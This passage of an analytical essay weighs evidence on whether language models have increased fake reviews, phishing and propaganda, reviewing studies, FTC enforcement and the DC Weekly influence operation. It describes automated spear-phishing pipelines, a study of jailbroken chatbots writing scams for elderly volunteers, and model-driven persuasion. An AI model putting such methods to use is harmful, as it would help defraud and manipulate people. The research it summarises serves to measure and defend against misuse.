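Even a perfect detector would not show how many of the 909 reviews were fraudulent. Amazon had marked 93% of them as verified purchases. Some could come from sellers who refunded the buyer, but honest customers who asked a chatbot for help would produce the same pattern, and Spero accepts that some reviewers may have meant well. Bazaarvoice, which sells review software, surveyed consumers and found that they were using AI to edit their reviews rather than to ghostwrite them, though people may not admit to ghostwriting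 in a survey. Still, the 3% is best read as a measure of how many reviewers use these tools, and the number of machine-written fakes on those pages is probably lower.

The link to fraud is clearer in app stores. Researchers at DoubleVerify, a firm that checks online advertising for fraud, told Fortune (2024) that they had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews supporting thousands of malicious apps. Such apps get few honest positive reviews, so most of these were presumably fake. But the firm didn't give the share of all reviews that were AI-generated, so it is unclear whether fake reviews had become more common or AI was just writing the ones people would otherwise have written.

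In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) used no detectors. They collected 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for reviewing businesses, and compared the weeks before and after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut a price or released a model. If people were using these models to write fake reviews, the reviews should have changed after those dates, mainly the unverified ones, since a verified review is linked to a confirmed transaction.

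Relative to verified reviews, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose slightly, by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. Across all of Trustpilot's unverified reviews, the rise in one-star ratings would amount to about 190 extra one-star reviews a week. Lerman and colleagues found no significant change in the number, length or similarity of reviews, but they did find short bursts of reviews for particular companies after new models came out.

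The effect came from new models, not price cuts. This fits the sceptics' point that better text helps a deceiver more than cheaper text does when delivery is the main cost. Lerman and colleagues think businesses were attacking their rivals with negative reviews, but they also suggest that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise. On Amazon, the reviews that Pangram flagged leaned towards five stars instead, perhaps because many came from satisfied customers.

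The Trustpilot result may overstate or understate the effect. An unhappy customer can use a new chatbot to write an honest complaint, and two of the ten dates concerned models for live conversation, which are unlikely tools for faking reviews. But if verified reviewers use language models as often as Pangram's figures for Amazon suggest, comparing the two groups hides part of the effect. The data also leave out reviews Trustpilot had already deleted, so Lerman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound and give no figure for the total.

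Trustpilot reports that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has changed little from year to year. Its software finds 82% of these, partly by detecting unusual activity and accounts that act together. The steady share is some evidence against a large increase in fakes, though it doesn't include the ones Trustpilot missed. Kay Dean, who runs the watchdog site Fake Review Watch, told ABC News that the platforms' efforts were "not nearly enough", since one person working without automation could find hundreds of fakes on any given day.

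Fake reviews now also reach shoppers who don't read individual reviews, through the AI-written summaries of each product's reviews that Amazon displays. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that these summaries give fake reviews too much weight, because the summaries pick out common themes and fake reviews resemble one another more than real ones do.

Shoppers have not stopped trusting online product reviews so far. In a January 2026 survey of about 1,000 Americans, reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), 84% said they trusted them, and a third said they trusted them more than they had two years earlier. A marketing company commissioned the survey. People are also bad at spotting fakes, so their trust doesn't show that the reviews are trustworthy.

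### The law on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published a rule on reviews in August 2024. Under the rule, a review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or materially misrepresents the experience, whether a person or a program wrote it. The law is therefore narrower than Spero's description of AI-generated reviews as illegal under US federal law.

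According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the FTC's rule also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, posting reviews as an insider without disclosing the connection, passing off company-run sites as independent, suppressing bad reviews, and buying or selling fake followers or likes. The rule took effect on 21 October 2024 with penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Issues Final Rule on Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The maximum has since risen to $53,088. The UK also announced a ban on fake reviews in 2024.

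For more than a year the FTC hardly used its new power. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. The law firm KJK (2026) reports that the FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and using reviewers who had never tried the product. The first cases followed in spring 2026. The FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement sold as making children taller, of rewarding customers for five-star reviews and having employees post fake ones. In a second complaint, it accused Premium Home Service of inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them.

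In October the FTC (2026) also sued the operators of a government impersonation scheme, partly over fake reviews. In November the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that it had, among other things, suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. The methods described in the letters and the spring cases are old and don't require a language model. Investigators may find these methods easiest to prove, so the cases are weak evidence of which methods are most common.

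The FTC has brought one case against a review-writing tool. In September 2024 it sued Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant had a setting for testimonials and reviews. According to a summary of the complaint by the law firm Hogan Lovells, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC saw almost no legitimate use for the feature. Generating a review is not the same as posting it, but few people have an honest use for that many. That December, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering the service. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chair.

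The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the agency found that the alleged facts did not break the law and that the order burdened innovation, contrary to President Trump's AI Action Plan. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". US policy on reviews now targets the people who deceive and largely leaves toolmakers alone.

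### How the three cases fare on reviews

The case for withholding language models is weakest for fake reviews. Adelani and colleagues showed that even the smallest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI never withheld, was good enough to write them. Withholding that model too would have achieved little, because Juuti and colleagues had fooled readers the year before with a home computer and a public set of Yelp reviews.

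The evidence for publishing is somewhat stronger. The best single detector in Adelani and colleagues' test was one OpenAI had trained on GPT-2's output, but its error rate was too high for a review site to rely on. Trustpilot looks for suspicious behaviour as well as suspicious text, and it could do that without access to anyone's model.

The evidence mostly favours the doubters. Fake reviews were already plentiful and effective when people wrote them all, and on Trustpilot, at least, neither the number of reviews nor the share it removes jumped once language models could write them. But Rytr's heaviest users and the promoters of malicious apps evidently found automated writing useful, and the small shift on Trustpilot suggests that better models lead to some additional abuse.

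The Trustpilot data also end in December 2024. Lerman and colleagues note that AI systems can increasingly browse the web and use platforms on their own. If they can open accounts, build a believable history and post without a person's help, they will reduce the cost of getting fake reviews posted, which has so far limited the trade much more than the cost of writing them.

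## Phishing emails: the experiments and what happened in practice

A phishing email has to do more than a fake review, which only has to look real to someone already reading reviews. It has to get past a spam filter, convince one person that the sender is genuine and get that person to act. Early programs wrote these emails badly or needed hours of human help. Today's language models write them well and can also research the target, but nobody has shown how much more money victims lose as a result.

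### Tweets, forgeries and nonsense

In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (2016), Seymour and Tully presented SNAP_R, a program that wrote phishing tweets aimed at individual Twitter users. It picked people who seemed easy to deceive or especially valuable, found a topic they often wrote about, and used a recurrent network to write them a tweet with a link. In tests on 90 users, the success rate was "between 30% and 66%".

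Seymour and Tully don't explain this range, which is too wide to be sampling error. If 30% of 90 people clicked, the true rate would probably lie between 21% and 40%. One possible reason is that they measured two kinds of success, clicks on a link and answers to a prying question. Another is that tweets are public, so other people or automated programs may have followed some of the links.

The test also had no control group. Seymour and Tully compared their result with rates of 5–14% for bulk phishing and 45% for manual spear phishing, but those rates came from other studies with other targets. SNAP_R also chose whom to approach and when, so tweets written by a person might have done just as well if sent to the same users at the same times.

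Seymour and Tully chose Twitter partly because an earlier program, Honey-Phish, had done poorly with email. It emailed 41 phishers to trick them into clicking a link, and only two responded, which Seymour and Tully blamed on the program's unnatural English. Twitter users tolerated broken English, posts were limited to 140 characters, and shortened links, which hide their destination, were normal.

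In 2017, Baki, Verma and colleagues returned to email in *Scaling and Effectiveness of Email Masquerade Attacks*. They imagined a criminal who breaks into an email account and copies its owner's style to deceive the owner's contacts. For their examples they used the published emails of Hillary Clinton and Sarah Palin. Their program was a grammar, a set of hand-written rules for combining stock phrases, rather than a neural network. They avoided odd English by writing most of the text themselves, and the grammar took five to six hours to prepare.

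Thirty-four people, mostly students, read six genuine emails by each politician, with the politicians' names removed. They then judged whether 16 more were genuine; half were fake. They were right 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of the eight fakes contained deliberate mistakes, such as the name Captain America. Readers identified the other two as fake 56% and 44% of the time.

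These results make the grammar look better than it is. Readers recognised 61% of the fakes but accepted only 45% of the real emails as genuine, and only 16% of Palin's. They knew it was a test and became too suspicious. People are less wary in their own inboxes, but they may also know a colleague's style far better than they could learn it from six emails.

Das and Verma (2019), in *Automated email Generation for Targeted Attacks using Natural Language*, replaced the grammar with a recurrent network. This removed the need to write rules, but the emails stopped making sense. One began "Sir we account access will do so may not the emails", whereas the grammar had produced "Great job on the op-ed! Are you going to submit?" Das and Verma did not show the network's emails to human readers. They mixed 25 of them with 100 genuine emails and ran three text classifiers, which were right 71%, 78% and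 91% of the time. A classifier that labelled every email genuine would have scored 80%, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the fakes evaded detection.

Part of the problem was a lack of examples. Das and Verma had 603 genuine emails and used at most 1,140 phishing emails, on all sorts of subjects, whereas Yao and colleagues had 617,000 short restaurant reviews. Emails are also easier to get wrong, because the names have to match throughout, the day of the week has to match the date, and the body has to fit the subject line. Baki and colleagues handled each of these by hand.

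### GPT-4, Claude and the experts

Once large pretrained models could write fluently, researchers began to compare them with skilled people. For the 2023 paper *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models*, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people through universities and sent them phishing emails offering a Starbucks gift card. One group got an existing phishing email, and another got one written by GPT-4. A third got an email that experts had written using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible, relevant and familiar. The fourth got one that GPT-4 wrote guided by those rules.

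The following year Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, automated the research as well. Their tool looked up each of its targets on the web, compiled a profile and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a matching email. They tested it on 101 people, again in four groups. The table shows the share of each group that clicked:

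| Email | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phishing email | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 69–79% | 54% |
| Written by a model | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by a model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

In the 2023 column, the lower figure counts everyone, while the higher one leaves out people who neither clicked nor answered a follow-up message.

Thin evidence suggests that the models caught up with the experts within a year. Each group in 2024 had about 25 people, so a measured rate of 54% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts' rate also fell between the two studies, presumably because the emails and offers were different.

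The experts and the models also had different tasks. In 2023 the experts' email included a logo and the name of the recipient's university, while GPT-4's included neither. In 2024 the experts wrote one email inviting their whole group of students to join research projects, while the tool wrote a separate email for each person. The 2024 result therefore shows that automatically personalized emails did about as well as one good email aimed at students and researchers.

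All the click rates are probably higher than a criminal could expect, because participants had agreed to receive marketing emails and the researchers had promised them a gift card. In the 2023 experiment, every email also had a footer saying it came from a research study, so some people may have clicked because they trusted the email.

The finding on time and cost is more solid. The team took 34 minutes to research a person and write the email by hand, while the tool did both for about four cents. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the participants, though participants had made this easier by stating their university and field when they signed up. When the tool's work needed changes, having a person check and correct it added 2 minutes and 41 seconds.

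*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2024 paper, estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. It also cites a simulation in which phishing paid so little that only people very willing to take risks would take it up. If that is right, a fifty-fold gain could bring in many new criminals, but profits could also still be very small.

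### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a study with Reuters journalists that tested emails from five chatbots on 108 older volunteers in California. The reporters had the chatbots write dozens of emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Twelve volunteers, or 11%, clicked on a link.

For comparison, Carrier Management (2025), which reprinted the Reuters report, says that employees at clients of the security company Proofpoint fell for 5.8% of the millions of simulated scam emails they received in 2024. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, whereas the 11% is a share of people, each of whom received up to three emails. The volunteers clicked on 12 of 268 emails, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's rate.

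No group received emails written by people, so the test can't show whether the chatbots did better than a scammer would have. The reporters picked the nine best emails, which may have raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen think the volunteers may have clicked less because they knew they were in a study about emails.

### A test on a whole university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of personal and generic phishing emails. It targeted all 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's regular phishing training. Most of the employees who had information about them online received a personal email based on it, and everyone else received one of two generic emails.

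| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, written by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the first row, which is the share of emails sent, not delivered.)

The two generic emails did about equally well, but the comparison is not exact because one was a survey invitation and the other a password warning. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, a test at another university with about 9,000 participants, also found that a model could match human writers. Using a model to write the usual bulk email does not seem to fool many more people.

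Czybik and colleagues report that personalized emails almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates the effect. Most people who got a generic email had no information online, and they may differ in other ways from people who did. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had such information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the email and the amount of information. Compared with this group, personalized emails raised the click rate by roughly three quarters.

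The emails were less effective when the models had more information about the target. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that would have made the emails seem personal. People with a large public presence may also be more careful.

The one human writer, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, did more than twice as well as the models, even with a limit of seven minutes per email. Only 99 of the researcher's emails were delivered, so the true click rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%. But the researcher needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails. In that time, the models could write about 930 on one graphics card, at 3 cents each, and those emails could be expected to get over 90 clicks. The models would therefore suit a criminal willing to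 settle for any employee, though writing by hand would still work better against a specific target, such as a company director.

The university had warned its staff a week earlier and told them to delete suspicious emails, and this training may have lowered the click rates. Exempting the emails from the university's spam filter could have raised them, but may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on these emails. Real attackers would still risk discovery through their sender names and web addresses, which they have to reuse to keep costs down.

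### What a click proves

In all four tests, people who clicked landed on a harmless page about the study. A criminal would have needed them to type in a password or pay, and some would have stopped at that point. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test couldn't explain why, as he didn't need the discount on offer. Clicks are therefore useful for comparing emails but are a poor measure of losses.

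Survey evidence is less direct. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people what they would do with emails containing different amounts of workplace detail. The researchers note that choosing "open the link" in a survey is not the same as opening a link. The paper describes earlier findings on the persuasiveness of machine-written phishing as mixed.

Even a low click rate can endanger an organisation, because one stolen password may be enough to get into its network. Czybik and colleagues therefore prioritise limiting the damage, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login and restricting what each account can access.

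### How attackers use language models

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda Networks, which had intercepted hundreds of thousands of malicious emails, to measure how common machine-written text was in real attacks. To estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing, they first ran three of them on emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Almost none of those emails could have come from a language model, so nearly all the flagged ones were false alarms, and the researchers could allow for that error.

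The researchers cautiously estimated that models wrote at least 51% of spam in April 2025. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. These messages are often short, which may be why fraudsters had less use for a model. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategy. The researchers also found many reworded versions of the same message.

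Spammers still save almost nothing on writing, as the cost model implies. But a language model can correct their text, which may win more victims, and reword it, which helps it get past filters that look for known messages. The 51% is a share, so it doesn't show that people receive more spam than before, and it covers only emails that Barracuda caught.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that scammers were using Claude to make their messages more believable and were using AI at every stage of a fraud. Anthropic had banned some of them for attempting phishing campaigns. Three former forced labourers from scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they had used ChatGPT in much the same ways as the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed.

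OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks, according to Heiding and Lermen, though not all of them were for phishing. Such reports show how criminals use chatbots but not how often, partly because providers can't see what people generate with models on their own hardware. Czybik and colleagues, for example, wrote their personalized phishing emails this way, using openly available models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

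### Losses

The FBI warned in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI "to commit fraud on a larger scale". People aged 60 and over in the United States reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud that year, or about $33,000 per victim, but that total covers many kinds of fraud, some of which don't involve phishing emails.

The trend in complaints is just as hard to interpret. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that phishing reports rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. ChatGPT was available for only a little over a year of that period, so other causes may explain much of the increase. Carrier Management reports that phishing complaints from Americans aged 60 and over then rose more than eightfold in 2024. Gradual improvements in the text are unlikely to explain such a sudden jump, which could come from changes in what people report or how the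 FBI classifies it.

The Canadian bank BMO was blocking 150,000 to 200,000 phishing emails to its staff each month in 2025, and the head of its cyberfraud unit was convinced that criminals were using AI to work faster and in more sophisticated ways. He may well be right, but neither his impression nor a count of blocked emails can establish who or what wrote them. To attribute a rise in losses to language models, investigators would need to know which victims had received machine-written messages and whether messages written by people would have failed. Complaints to the FBI rarely contain that information, since most victims have no way of knowing it.

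### A good forecast and a weak remedy

Phishing gives more support than fake reviews do to the fears that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-2. Brundage and colleagues predicted in 2018 that attackers would no longer have to choose between sending many crude messages and a few good ones. The Braunschweig emails support this prediction, since they were less persuasive than an expert's but more persuasive than bulk phishing and almost as cheap. The doubters were right about bulk phishing, where a model's text gained no extra clicks, but they gave less weight to the cost of researching each target, which models have also reduced.

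Withholding GPT-2 did little to prevent AI-written phishing. GPT-2 was too weak to write convincing personal emails, and models that can are now free to download. Chatbot refusals are also weak protection, because a phishing email can have exactly the same wording as an honest one.

Defenders have gained something from language models, though not mainly from published generators. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic offers only as a service, and asked how suspicious each one was. It flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to establish a false positive rate, since a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. An office that receives thousands of emails a day could not use a filter with that error rate.

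Heiding and Lermen doubt that any filter can infer a sender's intentions from the text alone, and would prefer email systems to verify cryptographically who sent a message. That would make it much harder for a stranger to pose as a colleague, but it would not stop a criminal who had broken into the colleague's account, the situation Baki et al. imagined in 2017.

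## Fake news and propaganda: whether readers believe it and how much there is

It is harder to say when a false news story has succeeded than when a phishing email has, since the email only needs somebody to click. Readers may take the story for real journalism without accepting its claim, or accept the claim while distrusting the article, and either way they may do nothing about it. In 2019, GPT-2 could already write news that many readers found credible. Two years later, GPT-3's propaganda persuaded people almost as well as real articles from Russian and Iranian campaigns. There is much less evidence that such text changes what people do. Machine-written news sites have multiplied since 2023, but nobody has shown that they have many readers.

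### GPT-2 against the *New York Times*

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain carried out the study of readers that OpenAI had arranged during GPT-2's staged release. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a *New York Times* article from May 2019 and had it write the rest. In the original article, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations protested against the American seizure of a cargo ship. Kreps and McCain picked the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts and showed them to workers on Mechanical Turk, about 500 for each model size.

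The researchers ran a second test without hand-picking the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, a program removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per model read one story each. Each reader rated the story's believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

| GPT-2 model | Hand-picked articles: found credible | No hand-picking: average score |
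|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | about 75% | 6.91 |

Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the larger models' hand-picked articles about as credible as the original article. Without hand-picking, the full model's score works out at about 3 out of 4 on each question. Its small lead over the next model came mostly from its best stories.

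Every article opened with words that a *Times* journalist had written, which helped GPT-2. The second test had no group that read the real article, so its scores can't be compared with scores for human writing.

However, the hand-picking was less strict than it sounds. The study's *Appendix* (2020) gives examples of the errors the researchers tried to weed out. One story explained "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, and another put a congressman in charge of a committee that doesn't exist. Both passages still appeared in the articles that readers saw from the 355-million-parameter model, and about two thirds of those readers called what they read credible.

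Their comments help to explain why. Many who noticed a mistake, or the lack of sources, excused it because the events seemed plausible. One reader thought the story sounded "like something Trump would let happen". Another cited its "specifics and quotes", which GPT-2 had made up. Larger models improved more on accuracy than on clarity or believability, but readers cared less about accuracy than about believability. Some readers were stricter, and one objected that the story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but none suggested that the author wasn't human. Few people would have thought of that in 2019, so readers today might be more suspicious.

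### Imitating extremists

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, one each on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings. The training texts included mass shooters' manifestos, speeches by the leader of the Islamic State and Mao's *Little Red Book*. The researchers gave each model the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed its last sentence back to it three times to get a longer text, and collected about 50 texts per model.

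They then listed the most distinctive words in each model's output and used a program to group the texts by topic. The vocabulary matched the ideology, and the groups were mostly distinct. But a model can pick up an ideology's vocabulary without being able to argue for it. One text from the white supremacist model called for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik had included such arguments in a manifesto to refute them.

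The centre did not measure whether anyone found the texts convincing or whether the texts could recruit anyone, though it planned a survey of experts and ordinary readers. Solaiman and colleagues write that the centre confirmed that fine-tuning makes GPT-2's text seem more human, but the centre's October 2019 report describes no test on readers.

The Middlebury researchers also suspected that the quality of the text might not matter much. Extremists try to swamp the discussions under popular videos and forum posts, and for that purpose a comment only has to look roughly like a reply.

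### From a credible article to a changed opinion

Kreps and McCain then worked with Brundage to test whether GPT-2 could change opinions (*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, 2020). They chose Huffington Post, Associated Press and Fox News stories about a caravan of Central American migrants. The full GPT-2 wrote 20 versions of each story from its opening sentence, and the researchers used the best one. They divided 1,506 people into nine groups, each of which read an original story, GPT-2's version, or GPT-2's version with a disclaimer that revealed its origin.

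No version changed readers' views on immigration. Democrats found the Huffington Post's story the most credible and Republicans preferred the one from Fox News, although the researchers had not named the outlets. The disclaimer made both parties trust the machine-written Huffington Post story less. Kreps and colleagues explain that it had no effect on Democrats' opinion of the Fox News story because Democrats hardly believed that story to begin with.

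The real articles didn't change readers' views on immigration either, so the result is better evidence of how firmly people hold those views than of GPT-2's ability to persuade. The articles were also news reports rather than arguments, and with fewer than 170 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Kreps and McCain did not find the result entirely reassuring. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they point out that in 2016 the Internet Research Agency wanted to harden existing views rather than convert people. A propagandist might also produce so much noise that citizens stop listening to the news. An experiment that measures changes of opinion after one article would detect neither effect.

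GPT-3 did better on less familiar subjects. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had early access to the model and tried it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. CSET's 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation* found that GPT-3 excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and did reasonably well at rewriting news from a new point of view. For a survey, people selected five of GPT-3's short messages against sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed the sanctions doubled after reading them. CSET credits this to people and GPT-3 working together, since the model worked best with a skilled operator and editor.

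Unlike the previous two experiments, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's writing with that of working propagandists. It used six articles that journalists or researchers had linked to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

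In December 2021, researchers asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with claims on six topics, including that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Each person responded to the claims on four topics without reading anything about them, and to those on the other two after reading an article on each.

| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim |
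|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a better-written prompt, best of three | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles, produced with almost no human work, had 83% of the original propaganda's effect (19.1 percentage points out of 23). The last row overstates GPT-3's effect because the researchers chose the best article on each topic by its results in the same survey. A propagandist would first have to test the articles on readers, and some of the chosen articles would have scored highest by luck.

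The topics probably explain much of why the effects were large. Most Americans know little about medical supplies in Syria, whereas many have made up their minds about immigration. Respondents also answered questions about the claim right after reading an article that made it, so some may have repeated what they had just learned without believing it for long. Both points also apply to the original propaganda, so the comparison between GPT-3 and the propagandists is more reliable than either figure alone.

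### Genuine, believable and true

Only 38.7% of readers in Goldstein and colleagues' study thought the original propaganda was trustworthy, fewer than agreed with its claims, so propaganda can evidently persuade some people who don't trust it. Readers found GPT-3's articles at least as trustworthy and well written as the originals.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) describes an experiment in which 697 people in five countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real Twitter users. They were still good at recognising false tweets, though slightly worse when GPT-3 had written them. Their average score was 0.92 out of 1 for false tweets by people and 0.89 for those by GPT-3.

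Telling readers that AI wrote a text may therefore do little to protect them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) supports this. A disclaimer did lower a story's credibility in Kreps and colleagues' experiment, but the two results are compatible, because a reader can find an article less credible and still accept its argument.

### Persuasion by conversation

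Language models have improved, but their articles are still not much more persuasive than those by skilled writers. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, though they did better in three cases out of twelve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI can match human experts at writing persuasive text. AI's advantage over ordinary people is clearer in conversation. In one study the report cites, people changed their beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to another person.

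Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with about 77,000 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation with a model that was trying to persuade them. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, an improvement of 41%. The message must therefore have moved them about 7 points and the conversation about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. (These are average movements along a scale, so they aren't comparable with Goldstein and colleagues' shares of people who agreed.)

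The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. When the researchers combined the most effective model, training and instructions, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points. In such conversations the model made about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive.

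Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, a much smaller effect than personal details have on phishing emails. An email about someone's own work may look as if it comes from a colleague, but an argument about taxes doesn't need a particular sender.

A propagandist would not need a model from a leading laboratory either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and trained a second model to predict which of 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of a version of GPT-4o.

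Outside a paid survey, a propagandist would have to get people to talk. The participants had to exchange only two messages to earn their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, which suggests some interest. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless call voluntary attention a "critical bottleneck", because the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best may also be the hardest to get people to have.

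Even a lasting change of opinion may not lead to action, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) concludes that AI can affect political behaviour too. Most other evidence on behaviour comes from fraud, such as Gressel and colleagues' test, in which people installed an app at the request of a friendly chatbot, a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

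### A propaganda site before and after

Researchers have one unusually clear real-world case of propaganda written with a language model. DC Weekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a professional template. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University revealed that it was part of a covert Russian influence operation. Until that September, the site had copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles, and one of the first included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

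For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 DC Weekly articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They chose that baseline because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money, contributed to the increase.

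They then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from a set of ten older and ten newer ones. Both kinds made readers agree more with the article's main point. The older articles had a slightly larger effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site equally credible whichever kind they read.

DC Weekly had copied its older articles from other outlets for free, so GPT-3 can't have saved it much on writing. But the model gave the site control over the slant. Previously, the site had depended on a few highly partisan outlets whose articles already had the slant it wanted. Now it could take an article from Fox News, or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model add the right tone. Notes left in the published text mention a cynical view of NATO and a favourable view of Donald Trump. Other notes show that a model also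 scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to publish.

Wack and colleagues also report that the site's articles became more varied. Their main measure is weak evidence because it averages how many topics each article mixes, so it would not show a change in variety across the whole site. The wider range of sources is better evidence.

The site's greatest success was a made-up story that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, not one of these rewritten articles. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. DC Weekly helped to spread more than a dozen such carefully crafted inventions. Wack and colleagues think the site's many other articles served mainly to make it look like a real newspaper.

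### Counting machine-written news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps the best-known count of sites like DC Weekly. By 17 March 2026 it had found 3,006 in 16 languages, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. NewsGuard counts a site only if there is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial part of its content and strong evidence that people hardly check that content. The site must also look like the work of human journalists and not clearly disclose its use of AI.

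NewsGuard has changed how it finds AI-generated news sites. In 2023 its analysts searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then checked the sites with a text classifier, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. This method works best when careless operators publish a chatbot's error messages. In March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a system built with Pangram, the company behind the 3% estimate for Amazon reviews. Pangram's software flags sites with a large share of machine-written text, and analysts then remove the false positives, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*.

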